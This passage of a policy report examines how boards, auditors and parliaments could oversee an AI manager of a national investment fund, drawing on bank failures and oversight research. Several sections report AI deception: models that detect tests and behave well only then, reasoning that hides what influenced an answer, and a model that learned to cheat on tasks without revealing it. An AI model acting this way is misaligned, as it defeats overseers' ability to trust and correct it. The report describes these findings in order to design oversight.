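φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here S is any set of the other facts, |S| is the number of facts in it, and v(S) is the model's output when given only those facts. The sum covers every possible S. In effect, the formula averages how much adding fact i changes the output, over every possible order of adding the facts.

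Suppose an AI manager puts 2.4 percent of a portfolio into a company with rising profits and low debt. Software then reruns the model, replacing the company's profit growth, its debt, or both with the average for all companies.

| What the model knows | Share of the portfolio |
|---|---|
| Neither fact | 1.0% |
| Rising profits only | 1.6% |
| Low debt only | 1.2% |
| Both facts | 2.4% |

Rising profits add 0.6 points if the model is given them first and 1.2 if it is given them second, so their share is the average, 0.9. Low debt adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so its share is 0.5. The two shares add up to the full 1.4 points above the starting level.

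But the answer depends on the starting level. If the software compares the company with others that also have low debt, it starts at 1.2 percent and credits rising profits with all of the remaining 1.2 points and debt with none. Both explanations are correct, and a manager that wanted to play down debt could choose the second. Twenty facts also have more than a million combinations, so software has to estimate the shares from a sample, and some of the combinations describe companies that could not exist. The method suits a model that reads a table of figures much better than one that reads a 300-page application, where it might assign a tiny share to each of 100,000 words.

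Another method is to fit a simple model to the complex one. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, does this for a single decision. It makes thousands of slightly altered copies of an application, records the AI's decision on each, and finds the simple formula that best predicts those decisions. An overseer can also fit a short list of rules to a year of decisions. Rules that match 95 percent of 2,000 decisions are a good summary of how the AI manager usually decides, but they get the other 100 wrong, and those may be the unusual decisions that matter most.

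The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use simple models for important decisions instead of trying to explain complex ones, since an explanation that matched a complex model perfectly would make that model unnecessary. Her argument works well for tables of figures, where simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones. It is harder to apply to reading contracts or judging a new product.

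Both methods can also miss deliberate deception. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a program that judged real people by race alone. The program could recognise the artificial cases that explanation software creates and judged those by a harmless factor. The explanations often pointed to the harmless factor. A supplier could use the same trick to hide that its model favours the supplier's own business.

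### Whether written reasons can be trusted

A language model can also write out its reasons, which is the only one of these explanations that most citizens could read. If it writes them before deciding, the text becomes part of its input and can influence the decision, but it may leave out other influences. Reasons that the model writes afterwards are weaker evidence of how it decided, because it may simply produce what a sensible investor would probably have said.

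Researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only 25 percent of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39 percent of the time.

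Written reasoning seems more reliable when the model needs it to solve the problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a similar test later in 2025 with hints that took several steps to decode, and the models nearly always wrote the steps down. But a preference for a familiar company takes no calculation, so a model could more easily leave it out of its written reasoning.

Overseers can also make the problem worse. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks, and it learned to cheat without writing about those plans. A fund that trained its AI manager to give reasons its committee liked might get more pleasing reasons for the same decisions.

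The models in these experiments are now old, but the trading agents in the 2026 trials also often gave inaccurate or unsupported reports. Writing out the risk of a trade did not make the agents' bets smaller.

An overseer can test an AI manager's stated reason without trusting it. If the stated reason for refusing to fund a factory is that the company had too much debt, the overseer can resubmit the application with the debt removed. If the application is still refused, debt was not the deciding reason, or at least not the only one. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the overseer should submit each version perhaps 20 times and compare the approval rates.

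### Which explanation an overseer needs

A company that the fund has refused needs to know why, so that it can correct a mistake or go to court. The board needs to understand the AI manager's strategy, meaning how it tends to decide and how it would behave in a crisis. The board cannot learn this from explanations of single trades. Suppose the manager makes 100 purchases, each worth 0.1 percent of the fund, and gives a sound reason for each. The board could read all 100 reasons and still not notice that a tenth of the fund now depends on cheap electricity.

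CFA Institute uses a similar case to argue that when software starts trades, people are accountable for the design of the system rather than for each trade. It recommends that investment committees regularly review how often the system operates close to its limits and where people have overridden it. This seems right for a board, which could never read thousands of explanations, but a company that is refused investment would still need an explanation of its own.

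Parliament and citizens need a justification, which is different from an explanation. "The manager approved the merger because it would let the combined company raise prices" may be an accurate explanation, but it does not justify the merger. People can also judge a justification without knowing how the model works. If the fund justifies a new railway by forecasting that it will carry 40,000 passengers a day and return 5 percent a year, outside engineers and economists can check the forecast.

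Public overseers need an AI manager to justify its large decisions, and they need tests of what drives those decisions wherever someone could gain from steering them. Courts and parliaments often judge human officials only by their justifications, since nobody can read an official's mind. But a clever manager can find a respectable argument for almost any decision. If an AI manager chose a railway because the company that made the AI sells signalling equipment, its forecast for the railway might still be accurate, but it might have passed over a better project.

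### AXA Rosenberg

AXA Rosenberg, a California firm that managed about $70 billion at the end of 2009, used a computer model to choose investments, largely without human involvement. One part of the model estimated how attractive each share was, another its risks, and a third, the optimizer, balanced the two and recommended a portfolio. The SEC's order *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) describes what went wrong, and the firm accepted it without admitting or denying the findings.

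In April 2007 two programmers connected a new risk model to the optimizer. Some parts of the risk model sent figures as decimals and others as percentages, and the programmers' code did not convert them. A risk of 5 percent that arrives as 0.05 looks a hundred times smaller than one that arrives as 5, so the optimizer largely ignored risks that many companies share, such as trouble in one industry. No independent reviewer checked the programmers' work, and the firm's simulations did not reveal the mistake.

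An employee found the error in June 2009 and wanted to fix it at once. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and the model's original author, told staff to keep quiet and wait for the next version. Clients were already complaining that their portfolios held too much in some industries. The error was partly the cause, but the firm blamed market volatility. In October a director asked about the model's poor results, and Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes.

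Meanwhile, a separate team in London, which had been testing the model because of the complaints, was getting close to finding the cause. Staff admitted the error to the team in September. The firm then corrected it in stages, but some members of the committee that approved the correction did not know there had been an error. An employee told the chief executive about the error in November. The firm told the SEC at the end of March 2010, after learning that examiners were coming, and told clients two weeks later.

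The error affected 608 of 1,421 portfolios and cost clients $216.8 million. According to the SEC (2011), the firm repaid this and agreed to a $25 million penalty, and Rosenberg agreed to pay $2.5 million and leave the securities industry for life. Investors separately won a $65 million settlement (Stempel, 2011, *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million*). By June 2011 the firm managed only $29 billion, partly because clients had left.

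The SEC (2012) called these its first enforcement actions over errors in a quantitative investment model. It faulted the concealment of the error, the false explanations to clients, the delay in fixing the error and the weak internal controls, not merely the bug itself. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), only Rosenberg and a small group around him had full access to the code, and he owned or controlled 21 percent of the parent company. Rosenberg was therefore the person best able to explain the model, but his stake gave him a strong financial reason not to.

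Feature attribution would probably have helped, since it could have shown that shared risks had almost no effect on the portfolios. But someone outside Rosenberg's group would have needed enough access to run it. The overseers of an AI manager could easily end up in the same position as the clients, with a supplier that controls the model and offers a believable explanation for bad results.

### Two Sigma

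From late 2021, a researcher at Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen trading models that had been working as intended. The changes led the firm to make investments it would not otherwise have made. Some clients gained more than $400 million as a result, and others lost about $165 million. According to the SEC's order of January 2025, staff had recognised by March 2019 that employees could alter important settings in live models without approval, but the firm did not properly fix this until August 2023.

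The firm repaid the losses and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. CFA Institute says the researcher altered models for nearly four years, but according to the SEC's dates, the changes lasted less than two years and the weakness remained for more than four. The SEC faulted the firm for leaving a known weakness in place, lacking adequate written procedures and failing to supervise the researcher. It later accused him of making the changes to increase his pay.

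Explaining individual trades would have helped little here, because software would have accurately described what the altered models did. The firm needed to know that the models had changed. A fund can check this with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone edits the file. An independent program could compare the running system's fingerprint each day with that of the version the board approved. The check has to cover settings and written instructions as well as the model. It also requires the supplier to let someone inspect what is running on its computers.

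### When the fund owns its supplier

Rosenberg's conflict of interest concerned his reputation and his share of one firm. A company that supplies AI to a national fund could have an interest in decisions across the whole economy, and the fund could own part of that company. Norway already has a mild version of this conflict. Many of its fund's staff build tools with Claude, and the fund holds shares in Amazon and Alphabet, which have both invested in Claude's maker, Anthropic. This matters little while people make the decisions and the fund's stakes are small.

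Suppose the invented fund owns 80 percent of the company that supplies its AI manager. If the supplier overcharges by 5 billion, the fund gets back 4 billion through its stake, at least on paper, so it has less reason to bargain or look for a cheaper supplier. The AI manager would also help choose the supplier's directors and decide whether it could merge with a rival. If the supplier asked for 20 billion to build data centres, a system made by the supplier would assess the request. The Sanders bill could create a similar problem if its commissioners used the AI companies' software to decide how to vote the fund's shares in those companies.

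A supplier could also profit from seeing the fund's plans. If the AI manager is about to put 5 billion into a listed company, and the news will raise its share price by 10 percent, a supplier that buys 200 million of shares beforehand makes 20 million. Insider-trading law may forbid this, but it can only be enforced if someone notices the trade. New companies face a further risk because, to apply for capital, they would have to reveal their products and costs to a system run by a large technology company, which might want to copy the products.

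An AI manager may be biased towards its supplier without anyone intending it, for example because it learned from text that praises the supplier's products. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that language models tended to score their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. An AI manager might likewise prefer applications that companies had written with the same model, which would push applicants to buy the supplier's product.

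### Disclosure, recusal and testing

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy. The supplier could publish its holdings and its dealings with the companies the fund invests in, and the fund could publish every decision that affected the supplier. Disclosure works best when people can respond by withdrawing their money, as many of AXA Rosenberg's clients did. Citizens cannot withdraw money from a national fund, so disclosure protects them only if parliament or an auditor acts on it.

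A recusal rule would forbid the AI manager to decide anything that directly affects its maker. The rule is easy to apply to a vote on the maker's directors, but the maker also gains when the manager refuses capital to a competitor or approves a power station next to the maker's data centre. A rule broad enough to cover all such decisions could remove much of the economy from the manager's control. Another company's model could not take them over, because that company may gain from harming a rival, so a human committee would have to make them. The committee would need its own budget, because if it drew on the same 300 billion as the AI manager, the manager could refuse other companies to leave more money for the committee to invest in the manager's maker.

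Testing can detect bias in decisions that a recusal rule doesn't cover. Testers could write 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except that one applicant plans to buy software from the supplier and the other from a competitor. Suppose the AI manager gives the two applications different answers in 100 of the pairs. If it has no bias, about 50 of those should favour the supplier, and chance would typically shift that number by 5. If 65 favoured the supplier, that would be strong evidence of bias.

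A test that finds no bias is less conclusive than one that does. The program that fooled LIME behaved well whenever it detected a test, so testers should mix their invented applications with real ones and cancel any approvals before any money is paid out. Even then, a test of ordinary applications could miss a bias that appears only in rare, very large decisions, such as one about a merger between the supplier and its main rival.

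Recusal is therefore the better protection for the few decisions in which the supplier has a large and obvious interest, while testing is better for the thousands in which its interest is small or hard to see. The testers should not depend on the supplier for their pay or their access to the model, and they should report directly to the fund's overseers. At AXA Rosenberg, the London team that came close to finding the error reported to the chief investment officer, whom Rosenberg had told staff not to inform.

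## Boards that had to oversee risks they did not understand

A board will learn most of what it knows about an AI manager from summary reports. Bank boards already rely on such reports to supervise traders whose positions few directors could explain. Between 2007 and 2021, UBS, JPMorgan and Credit Suisse lost more than $54 billion on positions that their directors had misunderstood or never discussed. Investigators later worked out who had known what at each bank, so the cases are good evidence of how warnings fail to reach the people in charge.

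### UBS, 2007

UBS, a Swiss bank, wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, mostly on American mortgages. Half of this came from collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of mortgage securities divided into layers. Losses hit the bottom layer first. UBS kept about $50 billion of the top layers, which had the highest credit rating and seemed almost riskless. But if many borrowers default at once, the losses can quickly use up the lower layers.

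According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), senior managers at UBS never received a total of the bank's mortgage positions. They saw only net figures, which left out any position that staff considered hedged, meaning that another trade should cover its losses. Some of the hedges covered losses only up to 2 to 4 percent of the position's value. If a bank held 10 billion of these securities and insured itself against the first 3 percent of any fall in their value, it would report a risk of zero but lose 2.7 billion if they fell by 30 percent.

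The bank's leaders were cautious about risks they could see. They repeatedly refused requests to take more risk in lending to heavily indebted companies. They had discussed a cap on the bank's total assets since 2005, but in March 2007 a risk committee rejected it for the time being. The bank trusted its other controls, which depended heavily on credit ratings, whereas a cap would have counted every security regardless of its rating.

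Some staff had seen part of the danger. UBS analysts gave investors a presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", though they did not expect top-rated securities to suffer. *UBS report lists failures in risk management* reports that staff were questioning the performance of the bank's in-house hedge fund within six months of its launch in June 2006. After that fund lost money, internal auditors told the risk committee that top-rated layers could lose value suddenly. The committee ordered an in-depth review, but it arrived after the market had collapsed. The Swiss regulator found no sign that risk staff had recognised the danger and deliberately ignored it.

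### JPMorgan, 2012

JPMorgan's chief investment office invested the bank's spare deposits. One of its London traders made such large bets on companies' creditworthiness that competitors called him the London Whale. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by a US Senate subcommittee, found that the portfolio holding these bets grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012 and lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

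The bank measured the office's risk by value at risk, the loss that the office should exceed on only one day in 20. In January the office went over its limit. The bank temporarily raised the limit and then approved a new model, which cut the office's reported risk from $132 million to $66 million although the positions were just as dangerous.

The new model ran on spreadsheets, and staff copied data into them by hand. JPMorgan's investigators later found that one formula, which measured how much a rate had changed, mistakenly divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 4 to 6, the formula would give 2/10, or 20 percent, instead of 2/5, or 40 percent. The investigators could not tell how much of the fall in reported risk came from this mistake.

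JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office exceeded its risk limits more than 330 times between January and April 2012. Another of the bank's measures suggested that the office's portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, but a senior risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage". The office did not report the problem to the board. When newspapers wrote about the trades in April, chief executive Jamie Dimon, relying on what his managers had told him, called the affair a "tempest in a teapot". The bank's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) described the office's judgment, execution and escalation of problems as poor.

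### Credit Suisse, 2021

Archegos was a New York firm that invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. It bet on shares through swaps, contracts under which Credit Suisse paid Archegos when a share rose and collected when it fell. Archegos left a deposit, called margin, in case it could not pay. In 2019 Credit Suisse cut the standard deposit on new swaps from about 20 percent to 7.5 percent, and the amount stayed fixed for the life of the swap. On a $100 million swap, the deposit is $7.5 million. If the shares double in price, the same deposit covers only 3.75 percent of a $200 million position. If the price then fell 10 percent, the client would owe $20 million, and the bank would bear most of that loss if the client defaulted.

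Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) describes a year in which the bank ignored warnings about its exposure to Archegos. By August 2020 the bank's estimate of its potential exposure had reached nearly $530 million, against a limit of $20 million. Archegos was also far over its limit in a simulated market crash, so the trading business persuaded risk managers to simulate a milder "Bad Week" instead. Archegos exceeded the limit for that scenario too.

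A committee of senior executives discussed Archegos twice. In September 2020 it set no deadline for reducing the exposure. In March 2021 it asked staff to switch Archegos to deposits that rose with risk, and to request another $250 million if the talks were stalled after a week. Archegos already had a proposal that would have required about $1.3 billion. It repeatedly cancelled scheduled calls, and over nine days the bank paid it $2.4 billion of surplus margin. Staff thought they had no right to refuse, but the contract let the bank demand larger deposits on three days' notice.

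The papers given to Credit Suisse's board of directors mentioned Archegos only once, in December 2020, among many other clients on page 47 of an appendix, and the minutes record no discussion of it. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer both recalled first hearing of Archegos on the evening of 24 March 2021. Archegos defaulted within two days, and Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion.

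### What the three failures had in common

All three banks produced figures that should have caused alarm, but staff doubted high estimates of risk more readily than low ones. UBS considered harsher assumptions for its crash simulations and discarded them as unrealistic. JPMorgan's office accepted a model that halved its estimated risk and rejected the one that predicted billions in losses. Credit Suisse staff had real doubts about a new method of calculating exposure, so they largely ignored its results instead of looking for a better estimate.

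Risk managers also had less influence than staff who brought in revenue. At UBS, they were under daily pressure to make quick, favourable decisions. At Credit Suisse, a salesman who had handled the Archegos account became head of the risk team inside the trading business. An analyst complained to his supervisor that everyone he would "trust to have a backbone" had left. Staff feared losing Archegos as a client, although the bank would have needed 316 years of revenue at the 2020 level of $17.4 million to earn back its loss.

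Past profits made the positions look safe. Swissinfo reported that UBS's investment bank had record results in 2006 and that its bonuses did not formally depend on whether earnings would last. JPMorgan's office made about $400 million in 2011 from a bet that companies would go bankrupt. Credit Suisse raised Archegos's credit rating several steps between 2012 and 2016, partly because the firm was growing.

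CFA Institute uses the term "governance drift" for a similar danger with AI agents, in which a firm widens a system's limits so that staff have to intervene less often, and never tightens them again. Credit Suisse did much the same in early 2021, when it doubled Archegos's limit in the crash simulation to $500 million although Archegos had already exceeded the old limit. Overseers would probably loosen an AI manager's limits in the same way after several good years.

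These three failures show that a board can have a risk committee, a chief risk officer and thousands of pages of data and still miss the largest risk. Three cases are too few to estimate how often weak oversight leads to disaster, and other boards may have had equally poor information without suffering a large loss.

### Better boards and more expert directors

After the 2008 crisis, the British prime minister asked David Walker, a veteran banker, to propose improvements to bank governance. *A Review of Corporate Governance in UK Banks* (Walker, 2009) recommended that outside directors of large banks spend at least 30 to 36 days a year on the job, with proper training and support that did not depend on the bank's executives. It also recommended that each bank have a board risk committee separate from its audit committee. The chief risk officer would be independent of the trading businesses,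 would report to both the risk committee and the chief executive, and could be removed only with the board's agreement. Shareholders would vote on the chairman every year.

*The Walker Review of corporate governance*, the assessment by Britain's Institute of Directors of Walker's July 2009 draft, called the draft's proposals on training and board evaluation "somewhat lacking in boldness". The proposals on risk officers have some statistical support. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, 2013) scored large American banks on how independent and powerful their risk managers were. Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better results during it. Careful banks may choose strong risk managers, so the study does not prove that the managers caused the better results. In 2021 Credit Suisse already had a board risk committee and a chief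 risk officer, as Walker had proposed, but this structure would have helped only if someone had passed the junior analysts' warnings up to them.

FinanceAsia reported that UBS's website listed only one finance expert on its board, and an investor complained that the board lacked experience. Appointing directors who know finance seems likely to help, but studies differ on how much. *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence* (Harald Hau and Marcel Thum, 2009) examined the careers of 592 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks. The boards of state-owned banks had less financial experience, and banks with less experienced boards tended to lose more.

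In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson (2014) found almost the opposite in the United States. Banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis and did worse during it. Both results may be right. German state-owned banks had many politicians on their boards, some of whom probably could not follow the business. American experts may have understood the risks and wanted them, because shareholders were making money. For a national fund, a few experts could help the board ask better questions, but the legislature should not assume an expert board will be more cautious.

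### People who check a machine's decisions

A fund's board could ask staff to approve every large decision the AI manager makes, but psychologists have found that people often rely too heavily on automated systems, a tendency they call automation bias. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, describes an experiment in which students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer that alerted them to problems and was usually right. These students responded correctly to 59 percent of the events the computer missed, while students with no computer responded correctly to 97 percent. The instruments were accurate throughout, so the students with a computer could have noticed every problem.

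Experience reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans after seeing a suggestion they believed came from an AI. The least experienced group classified 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82 and 45 percent. These were specialists who could see the whole scan, whereas members of an investment committee would usually read a summary that the AI manager had helped to write.

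In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to supervise government algorithms, and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask. He argues that the requirement can make things worse, because it reassures the public and lets agencies use systems they would otherwise have to justify. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the employee who approved the decision. Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the task and that their reviewers can catch its mistakes.

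Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to improve results when people were better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. The best reason for a national fund to appoint an AI manager is that it chooses investments better than people do, which is the case where adding people tended to make results worse. The fund's reviewers would then reject many good decisions along with the bad ones, and their judgement would decline as they lost practice in making investment decisions themselves.

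### Using a second AI to question the first

A board could instead ask a second AI system to find faults in the first one's proposals. In one version, called debate, two systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Proponents hope that exposing a false argument is easier than working out the truth alone. A director who could not assess a plan for a chemical plant might still follow an argument about whether its sales forecast assumed twice the present world demand.

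Researchers usually test debate with long stories that the judge cannot read. The debaters have read the story and can quote short passages to the judge, which software checks against the text. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters were people. Judges chose the correct one of two answers 84 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 percent after hearing a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent with no help. When weaker language models judged, debate raised their accuracy from 48 to 76 percent.

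Like these judges, boards have seen much less information than the system they supervise. But the story always contains the answer, and a debater can quote the passage that proves it, whereas no document can prove whether a new factory will make money in ten years. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge had all the information but less ability than the debaters. Judges still did better with debate than with a single adviser, but not consistently better than when they answered alone.

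Oversight also seems to get harder as the gap in ability widens. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested stronger models against weaker ones in games that imitate supervision and rated them with Elo scores, as in chess. A 400-point gap in chess gives the stronger player an expected score of about 91 percent. At that gap, the paper estimated that the weaker model would succeed 52 percent of the time in debate but only 10 percent of the time when it had to notice a malicious function that the stronger model had hidden in a program. Games are a rough stand-in for a fund, but the figures suggest that a board should not rely on a much weaker model to check a stronger one.

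A critic that looks for errors is easier to use than a debate. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes one that OpenAI trained to review computer code. The critic found more of the errors that testers had planted than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported problems that did not exist. People working with the critic made fewer of these false reports than the critic did alone. Too many false alarms would be dangerous for a board, because directors might begin to ignore all alarms, as Credit Suisse's staff ignored the exposure figures.

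The main objection is that both systems may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Models also tend to prefer their own text, so a second copy of the AI manager would be a particularly poor critic.

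Suppose an AI manager makes 100 large decisions, of which 10 contain a serious mistake, and a critic normally catches 80 percent of mistakes. If the critic's failures are unrelated to the manager's, 2 mistakes get through. If both systems learned the same false belief and it causes 5 of the 10 mistakes, the critic misses those 5 and 1 of the others, so 6 get through. A board that did not know the total number of mistakes would see 4 sound objections instead of 8 and might conclude that the manager was more careful.

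A second AI to check the first is still worth having, especially for errors that somebody can verify, such as a wrong figure or an overlooked contract clause. The board should choose one from another supplier, pay for it separately, and measure how many errors it misses.

### Tests that need no knowledge of the portfolio

Directors can start by asking for totals that don't subtract hedges or rely on models. They could have the fund's holdings sorted by what each depends on, such as cheap energy or demand for AI, and ask what the fund would lose if everything in the largest group fell by 30 percent. If 2 trillion of the invented fund depended on demand for AI, the loss would be 600 billion, twice the yearly payout to citizens. The calculation takes one multiplication. Directors at UBS would have found the bank's $50 billion of top-rated mortgage securities by asking the same question. People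 outside the AI manager's control should do the sorting, because the manager could make any group look small by dividing it up.

The board can check value at risk by counting, as it can the manager's other forecasts. If the estimate is right, the fund's losses should exceed a one-day-in-20 figure on about 12 or 13 of 250 trading days, though chance typically moves that number by 3 or 4. A count of 25 means the estimate is almost certainly too low. But the count can match the forecast for years before a crash, so the board also needs the simple loss totals.

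When an institution replaces a risk model, its board should receive results from both the old and new models for at least a year. In May 2012, JPMorgan returned to its old model and restated its Chief Investment Office's average value at risk for the first quarter as $129 million instead of $67 million. A director who had seen both models' results in February could have asked which was right without understanding the mathematics.

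Asking the same question in different ways can expose mistakes even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose one copy of an AI manager gives a steelworks a 70 percent chance of making a profit next year, and another copy gives it a 45 percent chance of not making one. The two figures should add up to 100, so at least one is wrong by 7.5 points or more. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied this idea to systems that people cannot easily grade, and reported that a chess program far stronger than any human sometimes gave very different evaluations of equivalent positions. Consistent answers are only weak evidence of good judgment, however, since they can share the same flawed source. UBS's risk measures agreed because they all relied on the same credit ratings.

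Planted cases can test the reviewers as well as the AI manager. Airports already test security staff this way, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. A fund could slip proposals with a known serious flaw in among those its investment committee reads, and cancel any approvals before money moves. If the committee approved 12 out of 20, the board would know, without having to understand the proposals, that its human review offered little protection. Even if the committee caught all 20, it might still be missing up to about 14 percent of such flaws. Catching 60 out of 60 would lower that limit to about 5 percent. These tests would supply the evidence that Green wants before anyone relies on human review.

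AI systems can sometimes tell a test from real work. Given one test and one real task, the best model in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) would have picked out the test about 83 percent of the time. Designers can make planted cases harder to spot by altering real proposals instead of inventing new ones.

The board can test its own reporting lines in the same way. An outside examiner could enter a fictitious breach of a major limit in the fund's risk system, with safeguards to stop anyone from trading on it, and measure how long the news takes to reach a director. At Credit Suisse, Archegos began regularly exceeding its exposure limit in the spring of 2020, and almost a year later nobody had told the board.

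## Public auditors, parliaments and citizens as overseers

A board that discovers an expensive mistake has reasons to keep it quiet, so a public fund also needs overseers who do not work for it. In most countries the main one is the national audit office, which checks the government's work and reports to parliament. Its financial audits check whether accounts are accurate, its compliance audits check whether officials obeyed the law, and its performance audits check whether the public got good value. *Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands Court of Audit* (Irrgang, 2021) describes a yearly review of each Dutch minister's spending, operational management and policy results.

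For the invented fund, a financial audit would check that the 10 trillion exists and that its valuation is reasonable. A compliance audit would check that the manager stayed within its limits. A merger that raised profits purely through higher prices could pass both audits. Only a performance audit could fault it, and only if the auditors measured success by something other than the fund's own return.

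### Who audits Norway's fund

Norway splits oversight between two bodies that report to the Storting. The Storting elects the 15 members of Norges Bank's Supervisory Council, which supervises the bank's operations and its compliance with the rules. According to Stortinget's *Innstilling fra finanskomiteen om Norges Banks representantskap*, the Council also adopts the bank's budget, approves its accounts, chooses its auditor and sets the auditor's fee. The people who run the fund therefore cannot pick a friendly auditor. The accounting firm EY audited the bank for 2024.

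The second body is the Auditor General's office, Riksrevisjonen, which audits the Ministry of Finance, including how the ministry carries out its responsibility for the fund. Riksrevisjonen cannot order a ministry to change anything, but in its *Annual report to the Storting on financial auditing 2024*, it closed all eight older cases it had followed up and wrote that central government generally acts on its recommendations.

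The Supervisory Council has begun to ask about AI. After reviewing how the bank's Executive Board controls IT, it questioned the governor in February 2026 about the board's response. The minutes (Norges Bank's Supervisory Council, 2026) show that members asked how the board was developing its own competence in IT, including AI, but they omit the governor's answers, so citizens can learn little from them beyond what was asked.

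### A guide to auditing machine learning

In 2020 the audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK wrote a joint guide for public auditors, and they updated it in 2023. Jan Roar Beckstrom, chief data scientist at the Norwegian office, summarised it in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*. He argues that auditors can do much of the work without highly specialised knowledge of AI, because many governance questions apply to any project, such as whether the agency had a clear goal and who will maintain the system once the consultants leave.

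Auditors need more expertise to answer questions about data. For example, they check that developers did not test a model on the same data they used to build it, because overfitting would then make the results look too good.

Auditors want the model documented well enough for someone else to reproduce the work. They also compare it with alternatives, especially if it is hard to explain. If a simple formula correctly predicted the outcome of 78 percent of projects and a far more complicated system was right for 79 percent, the agency would have trouble justifying the complicated system.

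*How to audit artificial intelligence models*, a summary by the UK's National Audit Office, warns that developers often concentrate on a numerical performance score and neglect legal compliance, transparency and fairness. Auditors also need to know whether anyone monitors the results after launch, since a model's performance can deteriorate as conditions change.

Auditors usually test fairness by comparing how often a system makes mistakes about different groups. Most examples concern people, but Riksrevisjonen's *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, which builds on the joint guide, extends the test to businesses. An auditor of the invented fund might find that the AI manager refused 10 percent of sound projects in cities and 20 percent in the countryside. It would be difficult to find out which refused projects were sound, because most of them would never be built.

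The guide suits systems that make thousands of similar decisions with answers that someone can check later. It is less suited to a language model bought from a supplier, because the agency did not choose the training data and may not know what it contained. The five audit offices and Brazil's have since produced a broader catalogue. According to NAO's *AI auditing tool*, the catalogue also covers changes to a system and monitoring while it is in use. Both matter more for a model that the supplier keeps updating.

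### What auditors have found

The Dutch auditors have tested individual systems most thoroughly. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that only three of the nine algorithms passed. One of the three partly automates decisions on whether people are medically fit to drive, so automating a serious decision did not by itself make a system fail the audit.

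Many of the faults were ordinary. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Two had outsourced their systems without agreeing with the supplier who was responsible for what. One of these, the office in charge of identity documents, could not check for itself whether its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly. The police did not check for bias in a system that forecasts where crime will happen. The algorithm most like an AI manager helped decide which businesses received pandemic support, and it failed the audit because of weak IT controls.

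*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) explains that the auditors picked systems partly for their risk, so the result of six out of nine cannot be generalized to the whole government. A later count covered more systems in less depth. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reported that the government was using or had tested 433 AI systems and had not properly assessed the dangers of about half. Only 5 percent were in the official register, so an auditor could not choose a fair sample from it.

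Norway's auditors examined four AI systems in detail for a 2024 report. They scored each requirement 0 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high) and reported a percentage for each ethical principle. This makes systems easy to compare but can hide a serious weakness. A system that fully met nine of ten requirements would score 90 percent even if the tenth was control over who could change the model and it had none.

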